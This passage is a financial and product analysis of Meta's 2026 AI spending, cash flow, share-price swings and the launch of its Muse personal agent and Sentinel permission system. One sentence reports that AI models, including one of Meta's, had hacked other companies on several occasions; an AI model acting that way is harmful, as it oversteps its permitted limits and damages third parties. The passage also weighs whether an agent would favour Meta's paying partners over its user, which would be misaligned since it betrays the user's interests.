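Microsoft had much more to show for its data centers than Meta. Nusca's *The limits to Meta's AI ambitions* (2026) reported that revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 41% to more than $100 billion for the fiscal year. Customers had also signed $678 billion of contracts that had not yet turned into revenue. The Next Web headlined its 2026 article *Microsoft's AI spending became cloud revenue. Meta's became a cash-flow hole*. Roytburg described cloud computing as an "escape hatch" for Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

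A cloud business did not guarantee spare cash, though. An investor's post on Longport (2026) compared the four companies. The Amazon figures are for the first quarter of 2026 and the others for the second calendar quarter:

| Company | Capital expenditure as a share of revenue | Free cash flow as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 51.1% | 1.3% |
| Microsoft | 45.6% | 21.8% |
| Alphabet | 37.5% | −4.9% |
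| Amazon | 23.8% | −9.5% |

Meta spent the largest share of revenue on AI infrastructure and other equipment, but Alphabet and Amazon, which have large cloud businesses, had less cash left over. Microsoft had free cash flow, fast growth and signed contracts, while Meta did not have all three. According to the post, the market was rewarding demand backed by contracts rather than the size of the spending. Contracts are better evidence of future revenue than an executive's forecast, but they are worth the full amount only if the customers can pay.

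Meta could have moved closer to Microsoft's position by renting out more compute. Mahaney argued that by not doing so, Meta was giving up revenue and free cash flow that could have covered some of its capital expenditure. Reports of a possible Meta cloud business had excited investors before the results, so Zuckerberg's preference for selling AI rather than compute may have disappointed them.

Zuckerberg's case for building Meta's own products on the compute gets harder to make as outside offers for it rise. If Meta can rent out $100 of capacity for $110, its own products have to earn more than $110 to justify keeping it, and more than $200 if another company offers $200. Li had described offers at multiples of Meta's cost, which helped her case that the data centers were valuable but also raised the return that personal agents would need.

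Both sides could cite the data centers' resale value. Morningstar thought they had more than one use while compute was scarce, and expected Meta to try to sell compute in 2027. Maher called the reported $10 billion deal with Anthropic a "strong indicator" that Meta could rent out capacity for more than it had paid. But neither company had announced a completed deal. Management's account of high offers described current demand, and it was uncertain whether such offers would last until Meta's new data centers opened.

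### From cash-rich company to borrower

Roytburg opened her article by claiming that "America's best businesses are turning into utilities". A power company builds expensive plants, borrows much of the money and recovers the cost slowly from its customers. Meta had traditionally needed far less equipment for each dollar of profit. Its free cash flow had averaged roughly $12 billion a quarter over the previous two years, but fell to $0.78 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Semafor noted that free cash flow could turn negative for the first time since 2012.

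The comparison to a utility fits Meta's spending and borrowing better than its income. In the United States, regulators usually set a utility's prices so that it can earn a modest return, and most customers cannot easily switch suppliers. Meta's revenue was growing 28% a year, and nobody limits its profit or protects its return.

Meta's servers also wear out or become obsolete much sooner than a power plant. To earn a 10% return, a $100 plant that runs for 40 years has to bring in about $10 a year after running costs, while a $100 server that lasts five and a half years has to bring in $24.50 a year. If demand for AI grew more slowly than expected, a utility-like Meta would have far less time than a real utility to recover its money.

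Nathanson made a similar point without referring to utilities. He thought that as Meta went from owning few assets to owning many, investors should judge it by its return on invested capital, which is its yearly operating profit after tax as a share of the money invested in the business. A company's profit can rise every year while this return falls. If it earns $20 on $100 of capital and then invests another $100 to earn $5 more, profit rises by 25%, but the return falls from 20% to 12.5%.

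Jones expected Meta's possible need for new capital to put downward pressure on its multiple, the ratio of its share price to expected earnings per share. The multiple was 21 before the results, according to Yahoo figures quoted by Young and the Invested. A drop to about 19.3 would cut the share price by 8% if earnings forecasts stayed the same.

Meta was not in financial trouble. According to Google's figures, Meta's quarterly interest costs had more than tripled since the third quarter of 2025, from $227 million to $783 million. But they equaled only about 4% of its operating income and were slightly less than the $859 million it earned in interest and investment income. These figures support the claim that Meta was becoming a borrower, but the worry about its debts depended on how much more it would spend.

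### The cost of 2027

Li gave no figure for 2027, but analysts on average expected capital expenditure of $174 billion and negative free cash flow of more than $20 billion that year, according to Small (2026), in *Meta’s Stock Just Took an Unexpected Hit. Here’s Why Investors Are Spooked*. Deutsche Bank thought spending could reach $215 billion, and Raymond James put it as high as $280 billion, about twice the middle of Meta's range for 2026.

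Cote-Colisson raised his estimate of Meta's 2027 spending to $176 billion, slightly more than the average forecast, but expected a shortfall of only $1 billion. He must therefore have expected Meta's operations to generate about $175 billion in cash, while the average forecast implied less than $154 billion. In the first half of 2026, operations generated cash at a rate of about $128 billion a year. That rate would have to rise by as much as 20% to meet the average forecast and by 37% to meet Cote-Colisson's. How much Meta would have to borrow in 2027 depended on advertising sales as well as the cost of data centers.

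If operations generated $154 billion and capital expenditure reached the $215 billion Deutsche Bank expected, Meta would be $61 billion short. At $280 billion, the gap would be $126 billion, more than the $90.3 billion of cash and securities Meta held in June. These gaps are rough because banks that expected higher spending may also have expected higher revenue.

Small went beyond the evidence on one point, reporting that Li had said Meta would not reconsider its pace until 2028 and beyond. On the call, Li had left room to change the 2027 plans in either direction.

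In April, J.P. Morgan had already forecast that Meta's free cash flow would be −$4 billion in 2026 and −$24 billion in 2027. After the July results, the bank raised its forecast for 2027 capital expenditure "meaningfully" but saw more flexibility in 2028. Morningstar noted that Meta, unlike Alphabet, had not materially raised its guidance for 2026.

A large overrun could still have justified much of the fall. If Meta spent $280 billion instead of $174 billion, and the additional $106 billion earned nothing, shareholders would lose about $41 a share before tax, compared with Thursday's fall of about $47. Total waste was an extreme assumption, since Meta could rent out spare capacity as long as other companies wanted it. An investor who saw a one-in-four chance of that loss would take about $10 off the price, so other worries would have to explain most of the fall.

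## Whether people would want an agent from Meta: the product arguments

Meta could recoup its spending on personal agents only if people used them, and the public could not try one until the launch on 8 September 2026. In the six weeks after the July call, the arguments were about whether ordinary people wanted software that acts for them and whether they would accept it from Meta. Critics also asked whether Meta could keep up with its rivals and how an agent that does people's shopping would affect Meta's advertising.

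### Demand for software that acts

Americans were using AI more and worrying about it more. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026, 51% thought they interacted with AI at least once a day, up from 34% two years earlier. When Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in late June, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned.

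People can use AI without wanting an agent. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a daily user, and almost nobody in Pew's results mentioned agents when answering an open question. An Economist/YouGov poll conducted from 13 to 16 February found that 23% of Americans used AI regularly and 58% trusted it little or not at all.

The most direct evidence on agents concerns shopping, and the surveys seem to contradict each other. PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* surveyed 2,299 US adults for a January 2026 report and found that they set firm limits once an agent would handle their money. In August, ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported a survey by the marketing agency Croud in which 69% of Americans said they would let AI buy something without their approval of the individual purchase. But Hale (2026), in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*,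 described a June study by Accenture in which only one in ten consumers already trusted agents to do this.

Croud's 69% and Accenture's one in ten can both be right. Croud asked what people would allow, and those who said yes may have been thinking of routine purchases such as dish soap, which attracted the most trust. Accenture measured trust that people already had. Of Meta's 3.6 billion daily users, one in ten would be 360 million people, and 69% would be about 2.5 billion. Only the higher figure fits Zuckerberg's forecast of billions, and it comes from a hypothetical question to Americans about AI in general, not about an agent from Meta.

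Shoppers' behavior was closer to the lower figure. *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026), published the day Meta's shares fell, reported that more people were using such assistants but that most still checked the recommendations before buying. They were especially careful with expensive or health-related purchases. PYMNTS's *Consumers Want AI to Shop With Them, Not for Them* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June.

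Zuckerberg expected people to adopt an agent that "just works", and the rise in everyday AI use makes this plausible. But people double-check expensive purchases because a mistake would cost them money, and an agent that is easier to set up removes that worry only if it also makes very few mistakes.

### Trusting Meta with it

On 10 August Zuckerberg described his own agent in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. The agent monitors his sleep, watches him train, plans recipes for him to bake with his eight-year-old daughter and orders the ingredients. *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (Osmonbekov, 2026) pointed out that Meta wanted this access while still trying to convince regulators that it could handle far less sensitive information. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into how Meta and six other companies protect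 children who use chatbots as companions. In January 2026 Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters.

Osmonbekov also recalled the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consulting firm improperly obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz. A more recent episode may be a better guide to how Meta would treat an agent's users. In early July 2026, three weeks before the call, Meta let people use AI to edit photos from other people's public Instagram accounts without asking the owners. Weiss (2026) reported in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that many Instagram users were outraged. The feature came from the same lab that was building the agent's models.

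Minda Smiley, an analyst at the market research firm Emarketer, was not surprised that Zuckerberg wanted a more coherent message about AI. But she told Ortutay that his optimism stood "in stark contrast" to growing anger at social media companies over claims that they had harmed and addicted children. She thought this could make it harder for Meta to build credibility in a field where it was "already a laggard". No feature of the agent could fully fix this reputation problem, and more trials over young users, due that year, would keep it in the news.

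Meta's reply was mostly technical. Zuckerberg told analysts that an incognito mode on WhatsApp and in the Meta AI app already allowed conversations that "even Meta can't see". In the August essay he promised a "fully private mode" for personal agents and compared it to WhatsApp's encryption. The comparison is imperfect because WhatsApp's servers pass on messages without decrypting them, while an agent that runs in a data center has to process a request in readable form to act on it. Meta would need some other protection, such as a sealed part of the server that its own staff cannot open. Even then, the agent would have to share some information with other people, such as the user's address when it books a repairer.

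Privacy also conflicts with Meta's plan to improve its agent by learning from users. On the call, Zuckerberg said personal superintelligence would need "a very clear mental model" of everything going on in a person's life. In a fully private mode, the agent could still know its user well, but Meta could not study the conversations to improve the agent for everyone else, or use them to choose ads. The effect depends on how many people turn the mode on, and Zuckerberg did not say it would be the default. PPC Land, which covers the advertising trade, noted that the promise applied to agents, not Meta's other platforms.

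Zuckerberg also wrote that people would not adopt agents they did not trust, so if billions of people used and scrutinized them, Meta would have shown that the agents served their users' interests. This does not follow, because by the same reasoning 3.6 billion daily users would show that Facebook and Instagram serve their users' interests, which the plaintiffs in the youth trials deny.

Zuckerberg also gave Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and to review each release against them. That adds a check on management, but he holds a majority of the votes and so can choose the directors.

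People sometimes use technology they distrust, though. YouGov found that 13% of Americans, and 23% of those under 30, had told a chatbot about a problem or secret they had told nobody else. Meta's privacy record might therefore deter fewer users than the polls suggest. It would probably matter most for tasks such as managing money, where an agent needs continuing access and a person has more to lose than in one conversation.

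A private mode would not help if the agent did something it shouldn't. AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes one of the essay's critics, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Zuckerberg's answer to such risks was that many agents with different owners would keep each other in check. This might limit the power of any single system, but it would be little help to someone whose own agent had paid the wrong person.

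### Rival agents and better models

Meta was late to agents. In May 2026, Google had unveiled Gemini Spark, which drafts emails, manages calendars and completes other tasks. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work in July for presentations and other office tasks, and companies were already using Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork for increasingly independent work. Osmonbekov thought Meta's focus on home life set it apart from all three rivals.

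The distinction between work and personal agents is weak, because an agent that can manage a work calendar can also find a free morning for the washing machine repairer. Google also had a head start on the information an agent needs, since many people already kept their email and calendars with it.

On 9 July, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, its current model at the time of the call. According to Weiss, Meta reported that the model beat Google's latest Gemini on tests of coding and reasoning, and beat older OpenAI and Anthropic models in some areas. Meta did not publish a comparison with those two companies' newest models. On one public coding leaderboard, Muse Spark 1.1 ranked behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Its attraction was its price, which Zuckerberg called "aggressive".

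A small difference in quality can matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent's task often takes several steps and a mistake at any of them can ruin the result. Suppose booking a repair takes ten steps and one failed step ruins the booking. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes about 60% of bookings. At 99% per step, it completes about 90%. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, which narrows the gap, but someone who has to fix four bookings in ten may soon go back to calling the repair company.

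Meta was counting on its reach, as Li had argued, and on its knowledge of users. In a January call covered by TechCrunch's *Zuckerberg teases agentic commerce tools and major AI rollout in 2026*, Zuckerberg said that much of an agent's value comes from the context it can see, and that Meta's AI was beginning to understand people's history, interests, content and relationships.

Meta's reach would help people discover the agent, because billions already had WhatsApp and would not need to find and install a new app. It is less clear that Meta knew what an agent would need to know about them. It had a detailed picture of what people like to watch and buy, but booking a repair depends on the user's calendar, address and budget. Meta cannot read private WhatsApp messages, which might contain some of those details. Users could connect their other accounts to the agent, but they could do the same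 with a rival's agent, and they would have to trust Meta first.

In the August essay, Zuckerberg partly undercut the argument based on Meta's reach. He wrote that people "always want to use the most advanced models", or the most advanced at a given cost, and called even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". The point about cost favors Muse Spark, especially in a free product for billions of people. He also wrote that competitors copy innovations within months. If so, models will tend to become alike, and reach and price will matter more, though Meta would still have to keep up.

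Zuckerberg's admission to employees in July suggested that it was not yet doing so with agents. The Decoder reported that when Meta began planning its reorganization early in the year, executives were "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code, a rival's product.

### An agent that shops and a company that sells ads

Someone who needs a new washing machine may spend several evenings comparing models, and Meta can show them ads from appliance shops during that time. An agent could make the comparison in a few minutes. Meta would then show fewer ads, and advertisers might pay less for each one, because the agent would choose by price, size and reliability rather than by the images in ads.

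If agents reduced the number of ads people saw by 5% and ad prices stayed the same, Meta would lose about $3 billion in ad revenue a quarter, or $12 billion a year, at its second-quarter rate. To replace that with subscriptions that each bring in $5 a month after costs, it would need about 200 million subscribers.

The actual loss could be much smaller. With fewer ads on offer, businesses would compete harder for the rest, which would raise prices. Many of Meta's ads also reach people who were not looking for anything, and an agent that handles deliberate purchases would not replace those ads. Google, which sells ads next to search results, is more exposed to agents that search on people's behalf. And if an agent saves someone an hour of comparing washing machines, they may spend part of that time on Instagram.

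A harder problem is whether the agent would work for its user or for Meta. Suppose one repairer charges $100 and pays Meta nothing, while an equally good one charges $120 and pays Meta $10 per booking. The user is better off with the first, but Meta earns money only from the second. Zuckerberg wrote in August that agents should share "a person's goals and values, not our company's", which suggests the agent should choose the $100 repairer. In January, however, he had said that Meta's shopping tools would help people find products "from the businesses in our catalog". An agent limited to that catalog would never suggest a cheaper shop outside it. Meta could label paid suggestions and let the user choose, as it does with ads, but an agent that keeps stopping to show sponsored options saves less time.

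Optimists could answer that agents give Meta new ways to charge, such as a fee for each completed sale. The Next Web called Zuckerberg's forecast "also a business plan", in which the consumer agent would bring in enough revenue to justify the spending. In the August essay, Zuckerberg added that billions of people would get a free version and that those who wanted more compute would buy it through an auction.

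Zuckerberg wrote that the auction would guarantee everyone "the lowest price possible" while directing compute to the most valuable uses. These aims can conflict when capacity is short, because the price in an auction then rises until enough bidders drop out. PPC Land noted that he neither specified the auction's rules nor considered a future in which nearly everyone has access but some people have much more than others.

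The essay also did not explain who would pay for the free version. PPC Land counted 6,542 words in it, none of which were "advertising", "subscription" or "profit". Paying users could subsidize the rest, as they do in many apps, but an agent's high running costs would make this harder. If subscriptions did not cover those costs, Meta would have to get the money from businesses, and the conflict over the two repairers would arise again.

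### Which doubts came from investors

The seven analysts who spoke on the main July call asked about consumer adoption and Meta's models, but none asked whether people would trust Meta with their health and finances, or whether agents would reduce the time people spend looking at ads.

Technology and media commentators raised the trust problem more often. Sherry Turkle, the founding director of MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self, told Osmonbekov that Zuckerberg's plan was "a dystopian view of a human future", because most parents want more time with their children, not an AI to take over part of it. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future supported open AI models but told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems. 404 Media suggested that anyone who believed the essay must have been "recently concussed". By contrast, Randall (2026),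 writing for financial advisers in *Zuckerberg’s AI vision collides with Meta’s $135bn spending reality*, weighed the essay against the 91% drop in free cash flow and asked about the near-term case for the shares.

Investors may have been concerned about trust even though the analysts didn't ask about it. Each analyst was supposed to ask only one question, and a doubt about adoption can include a doubt about trust. Investors also had a figure for part of the trust problem, the $2.4 billion legal charge. But Cote-Colisson of HSBC counted Meta's data on 3.6 billion users as a strength, while privacy critics saw Meta's access to personal data as a reason to stay away.

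The timing also limits how much of the fall these objections can explain. Turkle, Lane, Aguirre and PPC Land were responding to an essay Zuckerberg published eleven days after the shares fell. Smiley's comments were in the news by the morning of 30 July, but the anger she described had been building long before then, and investors could have taken it into account well before the results.

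## The launch of the Muse agent and the share price since

Meta's shares had recovered from the July fall before the public could try its personal agent, Muse. They closed at about $614 on 8 September, the day Muse launched, which was 14% above the close of 30 July and 5% above the price before the July results. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) went online at 3 p.m. in New York, an hour before the market closed, so the launch can explain only that hour of the recovery.

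### The recovery in August

Meta's settlement in August with a group of state attorneys general, over the effect of its apps on teenagers' mental health, may have helped the share price. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta will pay the states about $18 billion over ten years, depending on cooperation from TikTok and YouTube. If Meta pays in ten equal yearly installments, that sum is worth about $11 billion today at a discount rate of 10%, or a little over $4 a share.

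The settlement could have raised Meta's share price if investors had expected a larger loss. The shares rose by about $75 between 30 July and 8 September, and the settlement could explain the whole rise only if investors had expected to lose around $200 billion. If they had instead seen a one-in-four chance of losing $60 billion in court, they would have taken $15 billion off Meta's value, and the settlement would have restored $4 billion of it, or less than $2 a share.

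Meta also released an updated model, Muse Spark 1.3. The wider market probably helped too, since it went on to reach a record high in early October, according to Associated Press' *Worldwide drops for AI stocks send Wall Street toward its worst day* (2026). Some investors may have bought shares in anticipation of the agent, because Zuckerberg had said in July that it would arrive soon. It is hard to say how much each contributed. The shares regained everything they lost in July, even though investors did not know how many people would use the agent or pay for it.

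### What Meta launched

The Muse agent's interface looks like a text-message conversation. Users can name the agent, give it an avatar and choose how it writes to them, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. It reads email, books travel, fills in forms, negotiates and makes payments. It keeps working after the user closes the app, remembers preferences and makes suggestions without being asked. For example, it can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list. At launch it was available only in the United States, on phones and the web.

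Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer inside Meta's data centers. The machine holds the agent and that user's data, so one person's agent cannot reach another's. The agent works in a web browser that the user can watch.

A separate system called Sentinel controls the agent's access to the internet and to the user's accounts. When the agent proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. For example, an agent arranging a washing machine repair needs only read access to compare repairers' prices, but it needs write access to email them from the user's account. The user can grant write access for that task alone or for a limited time. If a repairer wants a deposit, Sentinel can hold the payment until the user approves it.

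Meta did not want the agent to ask about every small step, because people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them. The agent continues with low-risk tasks that the user has already authorized and stops before sensitive ones. Payments go through Stripe's Link service. Constantin (2026) adds in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that the agent cannot see passwords or card numbers and that every action leaves a record.

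These checks partly address the worry that an agent might pay the wrong person. They can stop a payment the user never authorized, but Sentinel can't assess whether the repairer is any good. The user still has to judge that, which uses some of the time the agent saves.

The launch version was less private than the "fully private mode" Zuckerberg had promised in August. By default, Meta could use the requests people sent to its models, though they could turn this off. Meta was working on a confidential version that would prevent it from seeing inside a user's virtual machine, and aimed to release it by the end of the year. It also promised to keep conversations away from its advertising systems. Constantin pointed out that until the confidential version arrived, this promise was only a policy that Meta could change, with no technical enforcement.

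Meta offered a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, told Axios that the free version should be enough for "the vast majority of users" and that subscriptions from heavy users would help pay for compute. The agent carried no ads, but Wang said Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce.

### The two jumps in September

On 9 September the shares rose 6.5%. They closed at $653.69, according to *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Trading Down 1.4%* (Rich, 2026). Analysts now had the agent's launch date and prices, which they had lacked in July.

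The shares made their larger jump on Monday 21 September, rising 11.4% to close at $741.25. Dina (2026), in *Meta jumps 11% as investors bet on its Muse agent*, attributed the gain to the agent, which had overtaken ChatGPT and Claude in Apple's download rankings in less than two weeks. The same morning, Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo raised his price target from $640 to $796. He wrote that Meta "now has a story to tell" on AI and saw potential in subscriptions from heavy users.

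A download ranking is weak evidence of lasting use. It reflects new installations, so it leaves out the many ChatGPT users who installed that app long before. It also does not show whether anyone opened a newly downloaded app again.

The rise added roughly $190 billion to Meta's value, well above the nearly $120 billion it lost on 30 July. Before the July results, Meta traded at 21 times expected earnings. At that multiple, $190 billion corresponds to about $9 billion of additional profit a year. Two weeks of downloads could not show that the agent would earn that much. Investors may also have concluded that Meta's AI lab could build a popular product, which would make its other plans more believable.

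On the day of the rally, Amazon blocked the Muse agent from its store and told users that unauthorized AI agents broke its rules. Within a day, Meta had also patched a security flaw in the agent's Mac app.

Amazon's decision matters more for the business, because a shopping agent is worth less if it cannot use one of the largest online stores. Amazon, like Meta, sells ads, and it has a reason to keep agents out because they would skip the ads it shows to people browsing its store. Making the agent more capable would not stop other companies from blocking it. Resy, a restaurant booking service, had already warned that it would delete the accounts of people who used automated agents.

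Investors did not seem troubled. *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Stock Price Up 1.9%* (Rich, 2026) gives a trading price of $741.90 on 5 October, which was slightly above the close on the day of the rally.

The first usage figures came out around the same time. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, based on internal data, reported that more than 3 million people gave the agent at least one instruction a week, and more than 4 million used it in some way. That was a fast start for a product that had been available for about three weeks in one country, but those users were equal to only about 0.1% of the people who use Meta's apps every day.

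On 12 October Meta released two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) describes them as its most capable so far and claims state-of-the-art performance on tasks for agents. But in November the independent testing company Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 on its Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That comparison did not include the Full version, and the index covers much more than the errands people give a personal agent. Still, Meta had a popular agent before it had a leading model, which supports Susan Li's argument in July that the company's reach would matter even without one.

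### The third-quarter results

On 21 October Meta reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26% from a year earlier and 2% above the consensus of $63.3 billion. Operating income fell 37% to $13.0 billion because of a charge of about $10 billion for the settlement with the states, and earnings were $3.83 per share. Without the charge, operating income would have risen 12% to $22.9 billion, and earnings would have been $7.40 per share.

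Free cash flow was −$2.12 billion, negative for the first time since 2012. Capital expenditure was $34.9 billion, so Meta's operations must have generated about $32.8 billion in cash, only slightly more than in the second quarter.

Meta had invested less than expected in the quarter. Analysts had forecast capital expenditure of $41.1 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Meta's stock rises as investors glimpse an opportunity* (2026). Jeffrey Wlodarczak of Pivotal called the spending and revenue "better than expected" and raised his price target from $930 to $960. But Meta again raised the low end of its full-year guidance, from $130 billion to $135 billion, and kept the high end at $145 billion. Since it had spent about $86 billion in nine months, it still had to spend $49–59 billion in the last quarter. Meta had therefore delayed most of the spending it appeared to have saved. If operations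 generated the same cash as in the third quarter, free cash flow in the fourth would be between −$16 billion and −$26 billion. Holiday advertising should raise that figure, but probably not by enough to make it positive.

Meta also announced a new class of non-voting shares, Class C. Existing shareholders will receive them in a distribution that works like a two-for-one split, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 694 Points as Meta Stock Slumps After Earnings*. Someone with one share worth $650 would then have two worth about $325 each. Their stake in the company would shrink only if Meta later sold additional Class C shares, which it said it might do to pay for AI. In July, Li had only declined to rule out selling shares.

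The new class also protects Zuckerberg's control, although a sale of ordinary shares would hardly have threatened it. If Meta had raised $50 billion by selling Class A shares at $650, his voting power would have fallen from 60.8% to about 60%. It would fall more if he had to sell his own shares, which carry ten votes each. Meta cited a proposed California wealth tax as one reason for the new class, and with Class C shares he could raise money for a tax bill without giving up votes.

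A few hours before the results, news broke that a New Mexico judge had ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A jury had found more than 43 million violations, so the penalty comes to less than $600 for each. It could have reached nearly $220 billion. Meta planned to appeal. The third-quarter profit does not appear to include the penalty, because the settlement alone accounts for the gap between $13.0 billion and $22.9 billion. Paying the full penalty would cost Meta about $10 a share before any tax relief.

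### From a gain in the evening to a loss the next day

In the first reports, Gerut wrote that Meta's shares were up more than 5% in after-hours trading, while MarketWatch reported a rise of over 4% that shrank to 2%. Jake Behan of the investment firm Direxion wrote that the market was willing to give Zuckerberg "some credit" for the agent, though Meta still had to turn it into meaningful revenue.

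The shares were down about 8% by Thursday afternoon and closed 7% lower, as both Kiplinger and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as AI spending jitters spark tech sell-off* (2026) reported. They had closed near $700 on Wednesday, so they ended Thursday at about $651. Meta lost about $125 billion in market value, slightly more than in July. The $25 billion penalty probably explains little of the drop, because investors could already react to that news before Wednesday's close.

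Reuters' *Steep bill for AI buildout punishes Meta, other tech favourites* (2026) linked the fall to the new share class and to doubts about when AI spending would pay off. Investors already knew about the new class on Wednesday evening, when the price was rising, though some may have needed the night to work out what it meant. A sell-off of AI companies also began in Asia overnight and spread to New York, where the chip-equipment maker Lam Research lost almost 12% after a slightly disappointing profit forecast.

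The two quarters compare as follows. Operating income leaves out the one-off charges.

| | July results | October results |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth | 28% | 26% |
| Midpoint of next quarter's revenue forecast | 1% below consensus | 1% above consensus |
| Operating income | $22.4 billion | $22.9 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $31.1 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | $0.78 billion | −$2.12 billion |
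| Low end of 2026 capex guidance | $125 billion to $130 billion | $130 billion to $135 billion |
| Meta's shares the next day | −8% | −7% |
| Nasdaq Composite the next day | +2.8% | −2.6% |

Meta's shares underperformed the Nasdaq by 11 percentage points in July but by only 4 to 5 points in October, even though the company's cash flow had deteriorated. The agent may have softened the reaction, since Meta could now show investors a product that people used. The better revenue forecast, which came from the advertising business, is an equally good explanation. The shares also had further to fall in October, because they started about $115 higher.

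Companies that sell data-center equipment rose on 30 July while Meta fell, which suggested that investors' concern was specific to Meta. But on 22 October, Nvidia lost more than 4% and GE Vernova, which makes equipment for power plants, lost 10.6%, as Meta's spending outlook fed worries about how AI companies would finance their plans. Investors seem to have doubted that Meta and its rivals could keep raising the money, since suppliers should have gained if the only worry had been that Meta would spend too much.

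Government bond yields cannot explain the fall. The yield on 10-year US bonds dropped from 5.13% to 4.96% that day as investors looked for safer assets, and lower yields normally support share prices.

The October reaction also weakens the earlier pattern, in which Meta's shares rose after strong revenue forecasts and fell after weak or average ones. The shares fell even though the forecast of $73–76 billion was mostly above the $73.75 billion that analysts expected. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell only 1.2%, so the wider market accounts for just part of Meta's loss.

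### How the agent could pay for the equipment

Zuckerberg said on the October call that the agent could eventually bring in more revenue per user than Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other apps. He expected the money to come from subscriptions, ads, shopping tools and other features. Six weeks earlier, Meta had launched the agent without ads. If Meta adds them, it will again face the question of whether the agent should recommend the best repairer or the one that pays Meta.

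In the second quarter, advertising brought in about $5.50 a month for each person who used Meta's apps daily. Meta would need 27.5% of the agent's users to buy $20 subscriptions to match that from subscriptions alone. That is hard to reconcile with Wang's expectation that the vast majority would be happy with the free version, so most of the revenue would have to come from ads and shopping.

Meta reported that more than a quarter of the agent's users shopped with it and that the average purchase was over $200. These figures are better evidence than surveys that ask what people might let an agent do. But people who try a new agent in its first weeks are probably more willing than most to trust one, and the figures do not show how often users bought something.

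The sums are still small for Meta. If one million of the 4 million weekly users each spent $200 a month through the agent, and shops paid Meta a 5% commission, Meta would earn $120 million a year on $2.4 billion of purchases. Its ads bring in that much about every five hours.

Subscriptions would need a very large audience to cover the cost of the equipment. If Meta spends $140 billion in 2026, the middle of its guidance, and spreads it over the five and a half years it uses for certain servers, the calculation is:

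- Depreciation per year: $140 billion / 5.5 = $25.5 billion
- Revenue per subscriber per year: $20 × 12 = $240
- Subscribers needed: $25.5 billion / $240 = 106 million

That is about 3% of the people who use Meta's apps every day, which sounds achievable, but it is nearly a third of the population of the United States, the only country where the agent was available at launch.

The estimate is too high in some respects. Buildings last much longer than servers, so depreciation is lower. Much of the equipment also improves ads and recommendations, and if half the cost is assigned to those, 53 million subscribers would be enough. Some people will pay $100 a month, and each brings in as much as five ordinary subscribers.

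Other omissions make the estimate too low. If electricity, payment fees and customer support take $5 of every $20, Meta needs 141 million subscribers. Without those costs, it needs 143 million to earn a 10% return on the money rather than just recover it. The $140 billion is also only one year's spending. In July analysts expected Meta to spend $174 billion in 2027, which would add $31.6 billion a year in depreciation and require another 132 million subscribers on the original assumptions.

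The calculation shows why 3 or 4 million users, most of them presumably on the free version, could excite investors in September without settling whether the data centers would earn back their cost. The spending could still pay off, because Meta never planned to recover it from $20 subscriptions alone.

### The sell-off in November

AI shares kept falling after Meta's results. At the end of October, investors worried that enthusiasm for AI had pushed prices too high, according to the Associated Press's *The sell-off for tech stocks deepens* (2026). On 5 November, Meta's shares fell as low as $583.80, just below their price before the July results.

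The wider market is a more likely cause of that day's fall than share sales by company insiders. *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a rout that day in companies tied to AI data centers, and Meta was one of the largest builders of those centers. *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Shares Down 4% on Insider Selling* (Ryder, 2026) linked the fall to the insider sales.

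The shares closed the next day at $610.15, slightly below their price on the day Meta launched the agent, so they had lost all their September gains. On Monday 9 November they recovered 5.1% and traded at $641.37, according to *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Shares Up 5.1%* (Lincoln, 2026).

| Date | Share price | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July | $585.61 | Last close before the July results |
| 30 July | about $539 | First close after them |
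| 8 September | about $614 | Launch of the Muse agent |
| 9 September | $653.69 | First full day of trading after the launch |
| 21 September | $741.25 | Rally on the agent's downloads |
| 21 October | about $700 | Last close before the October results |
| 22 October | about $651 | First close after them |
| 6 November | $610.15 | The day after the rout in AI shares |
| 9 November | $641.37 | Rebound |

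Two months after the launch, Meta's shares had returned to $610, leaving anyone who bought just before it with no gain. Investors were marking down AI companies in general, so the fall does not mean that they had stopped believing in the agent. Without it, Meta might have fallen further.

### What optimists and skeptics expected next

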